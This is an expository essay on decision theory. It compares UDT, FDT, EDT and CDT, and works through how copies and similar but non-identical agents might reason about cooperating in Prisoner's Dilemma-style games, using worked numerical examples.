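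Independent draws are also an assumption. If exact copies' random number generators return the same numbers, a shared probability has the same effect as a public coin. Their payoffs wouldn't change in the standard table, but at T = 7 they would lose the advantage of randomising. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that the best shared probability is 1/2 in a game that pays each of two players 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. Independent draws at that probability pay 0.5 on average, but copies with identical generators would always get 0.

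### Two numbered copies

A public coin with different instructions for each player is useful only if the players can tell which of them is which. Wei Dai used a problem of this kind in February 2010 to expose a fault in the first version of updateless decision theory. In the problem, an agent learns that it is one of two copies, numbered 1 and 2, and learns which number it has. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

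The first form of the theory, now called UDT1, chooses an output for the input it receives, not a whole map from inputs to acts. As *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes it, the algorithm works out the logical consequences of each output it could return and returns the best one. McAllister (2011) states this exactly in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let X be the input, Y a possible output and E a possible history of the programs that the agent cares about. A "mathematical intuition" function M(X, Y, E) gives the probability that E would occur if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each Y, the algorithm multiplies each history's utility by this probability and adds up the results. It then returns the Y with the highest total.

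For copy 1, this calculation depends on the probability q that copy 2 chooses A. Choosing A is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, and choosing B is worth 10q dollars. The copies run the same code but on different inputs, 1 and 2, so the output of one need not determine the output of the other. If the algorithm nevertheless assumes that the copies will choose alike, both options appear to be worth nothing. If it sets q at one half, both appear to be worth $5. The options tie in either case, and if the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

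Dai had assumed that an algorithm that chose the best output for each input would also produce the best overall strategy. In a passage that the post *UDT1.01* quotes, he says he expected this to "fall out of" the way UDT1 accounts for logical correlations between instances of the agent. The numbered copies seemed to be a counterexample, so he revised the theory to choose the strategy explicitly.

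The revised version, UDT1.1, compares whole input-output maps. In McAllister's formulation, the function becomes M(f, E), the probability of history E if the algorithm implements the map f. The algorithm finds the best f before it considers its input, then looks up its input in that map. Of the four maps for the numbered copies, the two that give both copies the same output pay nothing, and the other two pay $10 each. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, perhaps by taking the alphabetically first map. They therefore share a strategy in which copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, so their acts are always opposite.

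*UDT1.01* explains the fault by treating the agent's instances in different situations as players in a game with the same goal. Under UDT1, each instance chooses as if its output were independent of the others', so together they can get stuck at an outcome that none of them can improve alone. Suppose the numbered copies get $100 each if both choose A, $200 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose A, each chooses A, although both would prefer that both choose B. An agent that compares whole maps finds the $200 outcome directly.

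In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, numbered copies that use UDT1.1 would choose the map under which both cooperate. If T were 7 and each copy were equally likely to receive either number, they would do better with a map under which copy 1 defects and copy 2 cooperates. Each copy could expect a payoff of 3.5 before learning its number. Copy 2 would follow the map even after learning that its own payoff would be 0.

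Choosing a whole map requires a great deal of computation. *UDT1.01* points out that the number of maps grows double-exponentially with the number of steps at which an agent observes something and acts. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each step, and an act for every sequence of fewer than ten observations, there are 2^1,023 maps. A real agent would have to limit its search to a small part of this space, and agents with different search methods could settle on different maps even if they accepted the same theory.

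### Shared code or mutual prediction

UDT1.1 solves the problem for one algorithm running on two inputs. Commenters on Dai's problem disagreed about what links two agents' decisions. Dai saw two suggestions, that the agents run the same source code or that they predict each other.

One commenter considered mutual prediction more fundamental. If each player models the other, player 1's model of player 2 includes a prediction of player 1's own decision. This can happen between different agents as well as between copies. For copies, the recursion begins one step earlier, because a model of the other player is already a model of oneself. The commenter therefore thought that an account based on mutual prediction would lose little and cover more cases.

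The same commenter objected to treating one player's "cooperate" and the other's "cooperate" as the same choice just because they have the same name. Swapping the names of A and B for copy 2 alone changes nothing else about the numbered-copies problem, but the copies must now give the same answer instead of different ones. Copies with identical inputs can easily win a game that rewards matching names, but they cannot reliably win one that rewards different names. The benefit of shared code therefore depends on how the options are labelled, which is a problem for agents whose designers may have represented the same game differently.

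Dai replied that he didn't see how mutual prediction could work at all, and asked how it would solve his problem. Prediction alone leaves two consistent answers. If copy 1 predicts that copy 2 will choose B, it chooses A, and if copy 2 predicts this, it does choose B. The opposite pair of predictions would also confirm itself. Something else has to select one pair, and for copies it can be the tie-breaking rule in their shared code. Dai also wrote that the copies could obviously find some way to succeed, but he was asking whether reasoning about logical correlation alone would lead them to it. A commenter replied that ordinary expected-utility maximisation would be enough if the agents broke ties in similar ways.

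In a later discussion, one reader defended UDT1 by constructing a mathematical intuition function that lets it succeed. Copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each then chooses the best response, and both predictions come true. A critic called this cheating because the reader had picked the strategies first and then built them into the function. The example shows that UDT1 can win with the right beliefs, but a general theory would have to explain where those beliefs come from.

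### What each kind of correlation can justify

Correlation that arises only when strategies are carried out can justify following a signal in games such as chicken, where the best act depends on what the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so if the agents choose their strategies independently, even perfectly matched acts give neither of them a reason to cooperate. An evidential reasoner may still treat its own act as evidence about the other agent's. To argue for cooperation this way, it needs to know how likely the other agent is to cooperate if it cooperates and if it defects, and a record of matching acts under fixed strategies does not establish those probabilities.

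A link between strategies can justify cooperation even when the acts are independent, and the link need not be perfect. Take the standard payoff of 1 − x + 3y, where x is the agent's own probability of cooperating and y is the other agent's. Suppose that when x rises, y rises by a fraction λ of that amount. The agent then loses 1 and gains 3λ for each unit increase in x, so raising x is worthwhile if λ is greater than 1/3. For a causal decision theorist, λ is 0 unless one agent's choice affects the other's. For exact copies who accept the argument from identical reasoning, λ is 1.

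Even a perfect link does not always determine what the agents should do. Tohmé and Viglizzo apply superrationality only to symmetric games, because players with different payoffs may disagree about which shared strategy is best. Agents with different roles also need a rule that assigns an act to each role, as the numbered copies do.

For agents with different code, the hard part is finding λ. Their past games may not be enough to determine it. If no strategy changed during those games, two agents whose strategies always change together can leave the same record as two whose strategies are unrelated.

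## Logical dependence between algorithms that are similar but not identical

In functional decision theory (FDT), λ, the degree to which one agent's strategy follows another's, depends on the agents' algorithms. It is 1 if two agents compute the same function on the same input, and 0 if their functions are unrelated. Similar but different algorithms presumably fall in between, but FDT has no agreed rule for assigning them a value.

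### How FDT evaluates an act

EDT, CDT and FDT all rank acts by expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give formulas that amount to the following, where a is an act, s is a possible state of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state:

```
EDT:  U(a) = sum over s of  P(s | a) × u(a, s)
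CDT:  U(a) = sum over s of  P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
FDT:  U(a) = sum over s of  P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)
```

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. To intervene on a variable, the agent sets its value, deletes the arrows leading into it and updates everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, written FDT(P, G) because it takes her probabilities P and her graph G as inputs. The FDT agent's graph contains logical arrows as well as causal ones, so arrows run from this function to everything that computes it.

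When the agent plays against an exact copy, the graph has a single node for the function at the top, with one arrow to her act and another to her twin's. Setting that node determines both acts, so she sets it to "cooperate". A CDT agent intervenes one step lower, on her own act, which has no effect on her twin's.

Soares and Levinstein intend functional decision theory (FDT) to work for more than exact copies. Their FDT agent expects her twin's output to match hers because the twin runs "(a close approximation of)" her algorithm. They also say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent, the two outputs should still vary together. They concede that this requires a theory of similarity between functions, and that nobody has a complete one. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where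 Soares worked, goes further and says that two FDT agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, without requiring them to be copies. It acknowledges that the general treatment of logical dependence is unfinished.

### Two agents and two logical variables

A critic on LessWrong challenged the claim that FDT agents cooperate with each other in general. Let X0 be the output of one agent's decision function and X1 the output of the other's. Extended to cover differences in code, the argument runs as follows:

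1. An FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that her decision function returns it, and by changing whatever depends on that output.
2. If two FDT agents have different code, beliefs or goals, their decisions are two different logical variables, X0 and X1.
3. Whether the agent who computes X0 should cooperate therefore depends on whether X1 changes when she supposes a different X0.
4. FDT has no rule that settles this when the two computations are similar but not identical.
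5. One can therefore assume that X1 follows X0, and FDT will recommend cooperating, or that X1 stays fixed, and FDT will recommend defecting.

An agent who assumes that X1 follows X0 will reason as she would about an exact copy. If she instead assumes that X1 is fixed, she makes the same calculation as CDT, although she still describes herself as using FDT.

The formula supports premise 2. Since P and G are inputs to the decision function, two agents with different beliefs evaluate it on different inputs, even if their programs are identical. A defender could reply that most differences between agents don't affect the decision. *notes on can you control the past*, a set of comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that cooperation requires two instances of a decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". If two agents disagree about the weather but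 feed the same four payoffs into the same procedure, X0 and X1 may well be one variable. This reply reduces the number of cases to which premise 2 applies, but it doesn't cover agents whose procedures differ, such as two planners that stop searching at different points.

Premise 4 is hard to deny, since FDT's own proponents accept that the theory of similarity is missing. Some critics doubt that there is anything for such a theory to describe. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* questions whether there is any fact about how other functions would behave in an impossible world where one's own function behaved differently. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises the more basic difficulty that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. Its example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not.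 The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if the foreign convention is the opposite of ours. For agents from different developers, whether X0 and X1 are even the same variable could likewise depend on interpretation.

The argument shows that FDT is incomplete, but not that cooperation between different designs is a mistake, because under a finished theory X1 might follow X0 in many cases.

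### Approximating the same ideal

Sylvester Kollin, who posts as SMK, argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that the usual causal-style formulation implies that realistic agents should defect. Kollin compares two versions of updateless decision theory that differ only in how they evaluate a policy. UCDT intervenes on a logical graph, as FDT does. UEDT uses ordinary conditional probability, treating the algorithm's output as evidence, as EDT treats an act.

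For exact copies, Kollin's graph has one node, "UDT", with an arrow to each player's act. The node stands for the theory's complete table of recommendations, treated as one long logical statement. Real agents can't compute that table, so the realistic graph has three layers. The ideal theory at the top has an arrow to each agent's approximation of it in the middle, and each approximation has an arrow to that agent's act at the bottom. No arrow joins the two approximations, and Kollin assumes that the agents' errors are independent given what the ideal theory recommends.

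A UCDT agent intervenes on her own approximation. This deletes the arrow from the ideal theory to her node and changes only what is downstream of that node, which is her own act. Since the other agent's act does not change, defection dominates. The other agent reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. A UEDT agent leaves all the arrows in place. If she learned that her approximation had returned "cooperate", she would take this as evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that the other agent's approximation does too.

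An example with invented numbers shows how much the two methods differ. Suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each approximation matches the ideal with probability 0.9. The two approximations then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

| What the agent does in her calculation | Value of "cooperate" | Value of "defect" |
|---|---|---|
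| Intervenes on her own approximation (UCDT) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditions on her own approximation's output (UEDT) | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| Intervenes on the ideal theory above both | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The UEDT result depends on the agent's uncertainty about the ideal theory. If she already knows that it recommends cooperating, her own output gives her no further evidence about the other agent, who will cooperate with probability 0.9 in any case. Cooperating is then worth 2.7 and defecting 3.7. Kollin allows for this with the proviso that nothing "screens off" one output from the other, meaning that the agent knows no fact that makes her own output uninformative. This proviso is hard to meet for agents that understand the ideal theory well.

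A UCDT agent might hope that the other agent happens to use exactly the same approximation. If the probability of this is r, cooperating is worth 3r − 1 more than defecting, so cooperating is better only if r exceeds one third. Kollin thinks r will be far lower, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference between two approximations separates the nodes.

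Kollin compares cooperation between FDT agents with cooperation between two CDT agents who each regard a perfect physical duplicate as literally themselves. These CDT agents could cooperate, since each would think she was choosing for both, but a difference in the colour of their rooms would break the identity. FDT allows more differences, because only the algorithms have to match, not the rooms or hardware. But an FDT agent's control over the other agent's act still comes from identity, so she loses it when the algorithms differ.

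### What a close approximation would need

The parenthesis about close approximations in *Cheating Death in Damascus* looks like a mistake on Kollin's graph, because a close approximation of an agent's algorithm is a different node from the algorithm itself. Kollin finds no explanation in the paper of why a close approximation should be enough. Soares and Levinstein say that the outputs of similar algorithms should vary together, but they present this as a requirement for a finished theory and don't derive it from FDT.

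The wording makes more sense if one algorithm approximates the other. Suppose someone builds agent B by taking agent A's recommendations and adding a little noise. An arrow then runs from A's node to B's, so A's intervention on its own node affects B's act. Newcomb's predictor may fit this pattern too, if she predicts the agent by modelling the agent's own approximation. But B's intervention on its own node does not affect A, because the arrow runs only from A to B, so B's calculation still favours defecting. If different developers build two approximations separately, no arrow connects them.

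Soares and Levinstein use their XOR Blackmail case to explain why they don't simply switch to conditional probability. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so standard EDT recommends paying, although paying can't remove any termites.

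This example doesn't count against UEDT, which chooses a policy before the letter arrives and so refuses to pay. If termites have probability t, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × t on average. A policy of paying costs $1,000 × (1 − t) more, because the homeowner then receives the letter, and pays, whenever the house is sound. UEDT and UCDT do give different answers in Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion, and people usually take UCDT's answer to be right. Kollin isn't sure what to conclude from this case.

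Kollin also does not promise that UEDT agents will cooperate. An agent with little computing power may overlook the correlation or make another serious mistake. It may even reason much as a CDT agent would, since tracking only the effects of one's acts often approximates EDT and takes little computation.

### Attempts to restore a shared node

UCDT agents would cooperate again if both agents' acts depended on something each could set. Caspar Oesterheld suggested to Kollin that this could happen in easy cases. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is simple, so two agents might both compute the ideal answer to it and approximate only in harder situations. In the graph, the ideal theory would then divide into a node for easy situations and a node for hard ones, with arrows from the "easy" node to both agents' acts.

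Kollin objects that the agents would have to divide the situations in exactly the same place. If one treats a single extra situation as easy, their tables differ, and so do the logical statements that the nodes represent. Each agent would also need to be fairly confident that the other had divided the situations in the same place, which is unlikely if their computing power differs.

This objection depends on putting a whole table into one node. If each situation has its own node, two agents that compute the ideal answer to this game share a node, whatever they do in other situations. Kollin considers that possibility, and replies that a continuous range of situations has no obvious finest division and that limited agents can't see their situation in full detail. Both points matter in negotiations or conflicts, where agents may not even describe the situation in the same terms, but they matter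 less in a standardised game with four known payoffs.

Agents might also converge on the same method of approximation if it is a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option people choose without communicating because they expect each other to choose it. Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it would help UEDT rather than UCDT, unless the convention fixed every detail of both algorithms. A looser convention would make the agents' outputs more strongly correlated, which matters only to UEDT.

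All of this assumes that agents start from an ideal theory and simplify it. Instead, two developers might give their systems a few basic principles, which the systems refine as they gain resources. Small differences at the start, or accidents along the way, could then leave little correlation for UEDT to use. Kollin accepts this, but points out that such systems might also converge, and that UCDT does no better, since the systems' principles may not derive from a common ideal.

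Lukas Finnveden proposed that agents use what they know about the graph. Each agent knows that both approximations descend from the ideal theory, so it could act as if it were choosing the ideal theory's output. The result, shown in the last row of the table, is 2.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

Kollin doubts that such agents would really cooperate. Agent A imagines that it is the ideal theory and asks what to do against B, which it knows to be an approximator. B also imagines that it is the ideal theory, so it believes that two ideal agents are playing each other, and it cooperates. But A can see that B's choice depends on this belief and not on A's actual choice, so A defects and expects a payoff of 4. B reasons the same way about A, and both get 1. They could avoid this by choosing a policy before considering how sophisticated each of them is, but then the better reasoner might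 have to give up some of its advantage. The rebuttal is only a sketch, and Kollin leaves open whether a careful formalisation would reveal a real logical effect.

A commenter on Kollin's essay rejects the assumption that code determines the graph. The commenter argues that people add logical nodes to a causal model as a practical way to predict what happens when they make decisions, so different agents may reasonably draw different nodes, depending on what they care about. On this view, an agent may draw one node for "how agents like us decide in this game", with a slightly unreliable arrow to each player's act, and intervene on that node.

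The comment is right that a program's text doesn't determine how to model it. But the agent's verdict then depends on the graph she draws, and the two players may draw different ones. If one player draws a shared node and cooperates while the other draws separate nodes and defects, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4. Past behaviour may not show which graph is better, for the same reason it may not reveal λ.

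Another LessWrong proposal builds a small shared algorithm from the agents' common knowledge about each other, rather than comparing their complete algorithms. Each agent then lets this small algorithm influence its action. Both agents run it by construction, so they have a shared node even if the rest of their code differs. This resembles delegating to a common program, except that neither agent is bound by the program's decision.

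### An alien algorithm that behaves alike

Two algorithms can behave similarly even if their code is unrelated. In a forum exchange about FDT, one participant imagined an opponent that uses "AlienDT", a decision algorithm unrelated to the agent's own that nevertheless returns the same act with probability 0.9 in this game. The participant thought the agent should clearly cooperate, but couldn't see how a theory based on logical causation would reach that conclusion. If the acts match with probability 0.9 whichever act the agent chooses, EDT recommends cooperating, which has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, compared with 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 for defecting.

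One reply argued that if an agent knows only that her algorithm and an alien's return the same output on 90% of all possible inputs, the remaining 10% could include every Prisoner's Dilemma. She needs to know that the algorithms agree on inputs like the ones she and the alien have received.

Another participant answered that FDT's name already contains the solution. They had suggested "functional" instead of "algorithmic" because what matters is how the opponent behaves, not how its code produces the behaviour. Suppose Alice uses FDT and can verify that Bob, an alien, does whatever she does in the Prisoner's Dilemma when he receives her source code. She cooperates, because the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The same holds if she is confident for some other reason about what Bob would do if she cooperated and if she defected.

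The first participant asked what kind of dependence this was. Alice's and Bob's algorithms share only their outputs, so subjunctive dependence, as defined in FDT, doesn't seem to apply. Every decision theory tells Alice to consider what Bob would do if she did X, but the theories differ on what that means.

Distinguishing matching behaviour from responsive behaviour resolves part of the disagreement. A program that always cooperates will match Alice if she cooperates, but would still cooperate if she defected. If Bob reads Alice's code to predict what she will do, his action varies with hers, however different their programs are. The hard case is an alien who can't inspect Alice but tends to reach the same answers. To cooperate with him, an FDT agent must treat this tendency as a logical dependence rather than a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion problem.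 FDT provides no test for telling the two apart.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

Even between exact copies, FDT requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If a function returns "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare supposing otherwise to supposing that an ordinary sum has a different answer, and they accept that the theory requires such suppositions. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay that quotes them on this point, notes that FDT still has no axiomatic formal system, though it considers impossible suppositions easier to model than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

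The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks FDT is wrong to recommend cooperating even with a clone. His main technical complaint, which doesn't depend on that opinion, is that the FDT paper doesn't explain how to calculate probabilities under a mathematically false supposition.

Mathematicians make false suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, and they accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact cooperates, then "if FDT defected, the twin would defect" and "if FDT defected, the twin would cooperate" would both be true, and an agent could learn nothing from either. Schwarz adds that an agent who supposes this falsehood should presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Her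 revised beliefs would then break the laws of probability. Defenders of FDT reply that theories of logical uncertainty allow an agent to be certain of some axioms without being certain of everything they entail.

Schwarz also asks what an agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT gives a different output. Suppose FDT returns B for one decision problem, P, and B′ for another, P′. If she supposes that FDT returns A for P, does it still return B′ for P′? The same question arose for X0 and X1, because agents with different beliefs or payoffs face different problems. If the output for P′ stays fixed, an agent's choice never affects the choice of anyone whose problem differs from hers. If it may change, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

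He suggests that the agent could instead suppose something possible, that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents do or could exist, so the logical difficulties disappear. In a game between agents of different design, though, she would still have to decide whether the other player is the same kind of agent.

Schwarz would instead obtain cooperation by building CDT agents who care about each other. If each player in the standard game valued the other's payoff as much as their own, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each, mutual defection 2, and either of the mixed outcomes 4. Cooperation would then be the dominant choice, however differently the two agents reasoned. But this solution changes the agents' goals so that their preferences no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

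### Twins in different roles

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that FDT as published fails even against an exact copy if the two players learn that they have different roles. In the essay's example, someone clones a deterministic agent, randomly makes one of the pair a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. They can't communicate. The payoffs differ from those in the standard table, and the inmate's payoff comes first in each cell.

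| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard gets 1 more than an inmate would in the same position, and defection dominates for both. In the published version of FDT, an agent's observations are an input to its decision function, so the guard intervenes on FDT(P, G, guard) and the inmate on FDT(P, G, inmate). A function can return "defect" for a guard and "cooperate" for an inmate without contradiction, so the essay concludes that neither output depends on the other. Each twin treats the other's act as fixed and defects, which gives the inmate −1 and the guard 0.

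Twins whose policy is to cooperate in either role would get 3 and 4. An agent that knew this game was coming would want that policy, so it wouldn't choose to follow published FDT. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticise CDT because it advises agents to change their decision method as soon as they can.

The essay grants that both outputs may depend on some common computation, C, but points out that published FDT intervenes on the agent's own output, which deletes the arrow from C to that output. Kollin's graph has the same obstacle, although here the twins run the same program and only their inputs differ.

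A reader named Menotim then pointed out a footnote in the FDT paper describing a version its authors prefer, in which the decision function returns a complete policy instead of a single act. The graph gains a policy node above the guard's decision and the inmate's, and the agent intervenes there. Before the twins learn their roles, mutual cooperation has an expected payoff of 3.5. The two policies under which only one twin cooperates give 0.5, and mutual defection gives −0.5, so the twins cooperate. The essay's author accepted the correction and limited the criticism to the published formulation. UDT1 had the same fault with numbered copies, which UDT1.1 fixed in the same way.

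The repair works because one algorithm, with one set of beliefs, chooses for both roles. Agents with different priors may disagree about which policy is best. Agents with different goals may also lack a common scale for their payoffs. The twins have a common scale, and either could have been given either role, so it makes sense for them to average the guard's payoff with the inmate's to get 3.5.

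Suppose instead that the guard and the inmate are different agents with unrelated goals. Multiplying all the guard's payoffs by ten doesn't change the guard's preferences, because only the relative sizes of the differences between one agent's utilities matter. But the average payoff is now (3 + 40) / 2 = 21.5 for mutual cooperation and (−5 + 60) / 2 = 27.5 if the inmate cooperates and the guard defects. The "best" shared policy has therefore changed without any change in preferences. Before such agents can intervene on a common policy, they need a common way to weigh one agent's goals against the other's, and neither FDT nor the payoff table provides one.

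## Similarity as evidence about the other player's choice

An agent who uses EDT needs only two probabilities: the chance that the other player cooperates if she cooperates, and the chance that the other player cooperates if she defects. She doesn't need to know whether their algorithms share a logical node. She can estimate both probabilities even for a player whose code she has never seen, although her estimates may be poor.

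### The evidential threshold

Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and b the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is then worth aR + (1 − a)S to her, and defecting is worth bT + (1 − b)P. She should cooperate if

a(R − S) − b(T − P) > P − S.

With the standard payoffs this becomes 3a − 3b > 1, so she should cooperate when a − b is greater than 1/3.

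| a | b | a − b | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | Cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Defect |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | Cooperate |

A high chance of meeting a cooperator is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to be the better choice. When a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, the other player will probably cooperate whether or not the agent does, so she does better by defecting. When a is 0.4 and b is 0, the other player will probably defect, but she still cooperates because if she defects, she can be certain that he will too.

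The difference a − b has the same role here as λ had for strategies. But each agent estimates it for itself, so two players in the same game can have different values.

How alike the players must be for EDT to recommend cooperating depends on the payoffs. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) uses a game in which cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other $1,000,000. Lewis averages the agent's confidence that the other player will match her if she cooperates and her confidence that the other player will match her if she defects. EDT recommends cooperating if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. In Lewis's game the threshold is 0.5005, and almost any fellow human might be similar enough to meet it. In the standard table r is 1/3, so the average must exceed 2/3. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting.

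### Superrationality

Superrationality is the limiting case in which a is 1 and b is 0. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, had ordinary people in mind rather than exact copies. He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly about the same situation must reach the same answer. For example, a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, although their brains differ and neither influences the other. Rational players in a symmetric game can likewise expect to choose alike, and each prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

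Hofstadter also requires superrational players to rely on each other to be rational, to rely on each other in turn, and so on. For symmetric games, Fourny (2017) proves that superrational outcomes satisfy two criteria that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed for players who believe that their strategies depend on each other.

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, C to cooperate or D to defect, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid both players $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

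Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and even the players who cooperated gave what he considered the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to print that he was a defector. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were. That might have helped, but the larger difficulty is that people don't agree on the answer to this game as they do on the answer to a long division problem. Lewis and Hofstadter both thought hard about the game and reached opposite conclusions. A player who knows this cannot set a at 1 and b at 0 merely because the other player is intelligent.

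Reasoning from similarity can also make small doubts grow. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each decide whether to push a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100, but if nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. A player who feels a slight urge to push may infer that the others feel it too, which makes pushing look safer and strengthens the urge. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". The game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody gains by pushing if the others refrain, but players who reason from similarity have the same weakness in both games, because their own hesitation is evidence that other players are hesitating.

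### Buhler's conditions for players who are not copies

Jim Buhler tried to specify how two different players must resemble each other for superrational cooperation to make sense. In his account, Alice cooperates with Bob if she gives enough credence to two claims: that their decisions are "entangled", so that whatever one does in this game, the other does too, and that entanglement is a reason to act. She needs both because two copies of a CDT agent are also entangled, but they ignore the link and defect.

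Entanglement in turn has three requirements:

- Alice and Bob have compatible decision theories, for instance two theories that both allow for superrationality.
- They form beliefs in similar ways, at least in this situation, and neither can change how they do so without the other.
- They have seen compatible evidence.

A shared decision theory isn't enough for mutual cooperation. In one of Buhler's examples, John and Arif both use EDT, but only John believes that their decisions are entangled. With the standard payoffs, John would cooperate and get 0, while Arif would defect and get 4.

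In an appendix, Buhler works out how confident Alice must be that she and Bob are entangled before she should cooperate. Let α be her credence that they are entangled, and let Γ be the chance that Bob cooperates if they aren't. Then a, the chance that Bob cooperates if Alice does, is α + (1 − α)Γ, and b, the chance that he cooperates if she defects, is (1 − α)Γ, so a − b is α. With the standard payoffs, Alice should cooperate if α is above 1/3, whatever Γ is. That threshold is modest, but entanglement has three requirements, and α is the probability that all of them hold. If Alice gives the first a probability of 0.7, and each of the others 0.7 given those before it, α is 0.343, just high enough for her to cooperate.

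Γ drops out of the threshold only because defecting gains Alice exactly 1 whatever Bob does. If T is 5, defecting gains her 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and the threshold becomes (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ). This rises from 1/3, if an unentangled Bob always defects, to 1/2, if he always cooperates. An Alice whose α is 0.4 would therefore cooperate if she thought an unentangled Bob was unlikely to cooperate, and defect if she thought he probably would. In such games she has to estimate how unentangled players behave as well as how similar she and Bob are, and Buhler leaves open how she should estimate their behavior.

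A commenter objected that it shouldn't matter whether Alice and Bob form their beliefs in similar ways. The commenter argued that if they share a decision theory and all their beliefs, including the belief that they share these, they should cooperate even if they reached those beliefs by completely different methods. Buhler replied with a case in which Bob always cooperates. Alice may cooperate because she believes that their decisions are entangled, but Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected. Her belief is therefore false, and her payoff is 1 lower than if she had defected.

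Both are right about different things. Alice's beliefs determine which choice is best under EDT, regardless of how she formed them. Whether she does well by following EDT depends on whether a and b are accurate, and how the players formed their beliefs is some of the best evidence she has about that. If Bob would still believe in the link even if she stopped believing in it, she has overestimated a − b.

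### What the agent already knows

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who favours an updateless form of EDT, defines the strength of the correlation between two players' choices as this difference, a − b. He imagines two strangers from civilisations that meet once through a wormhole. Each has been taken from everyday life and has spent a day deciding how kindly to treat an alien, so their decisions are probably correlated. But he finds it plausible that the correlation is extremely small, because much of it is likely to be "screened off" by things the agent has already seen, such as how other people play the game.

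An invented example shows how easily the correlation can weaken. Suppose the agent and the other player belong to a population in which everyone cooperates with the same probability, either 0.8 or 0.2. The agent considers the two values equally likely and treats her own act as one more sample from the population. Then a is 0.68, b is 0.32, and the difference of 0.36 is just enough for her to cooperate.

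If she first sees a third member of the population cooperate, her probability for the cooperative population rises to 0.8. Then a rises to about 0.76 and b to 0.5, so the difference falls to about 0.26 and she defects. If she instead sees the third member defect, a is 0.5 and b is about 0.24. The difference is again about 0.26, so she also defects in this case, although she would have cooperated had she seen neither.

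Christiano replies that the effective correlation is likely to be much larger for an updateless agent. If such an agent compares "cooperate whatever I see" with "defect whatever I see" from its prior, it still has a difference of 0.36 and cooperates. This helps only agents who accept updatelessness, and both players must have priors under which their policies are correlated.

Superior computing power can have the same effect as an observation. Dai pointed out in 2009 that a player who can simulate the other and learn its move has no uncertainty left, and without uncertainty there is no correlation. The stronger player then defects. A weaker player who foresees this defects too, and both get 1 instead of a possible 3. Dai didn't know how to prevent this in his own theory, because the part that estimates logical consequences might run the simulation before the agent can choose not to.

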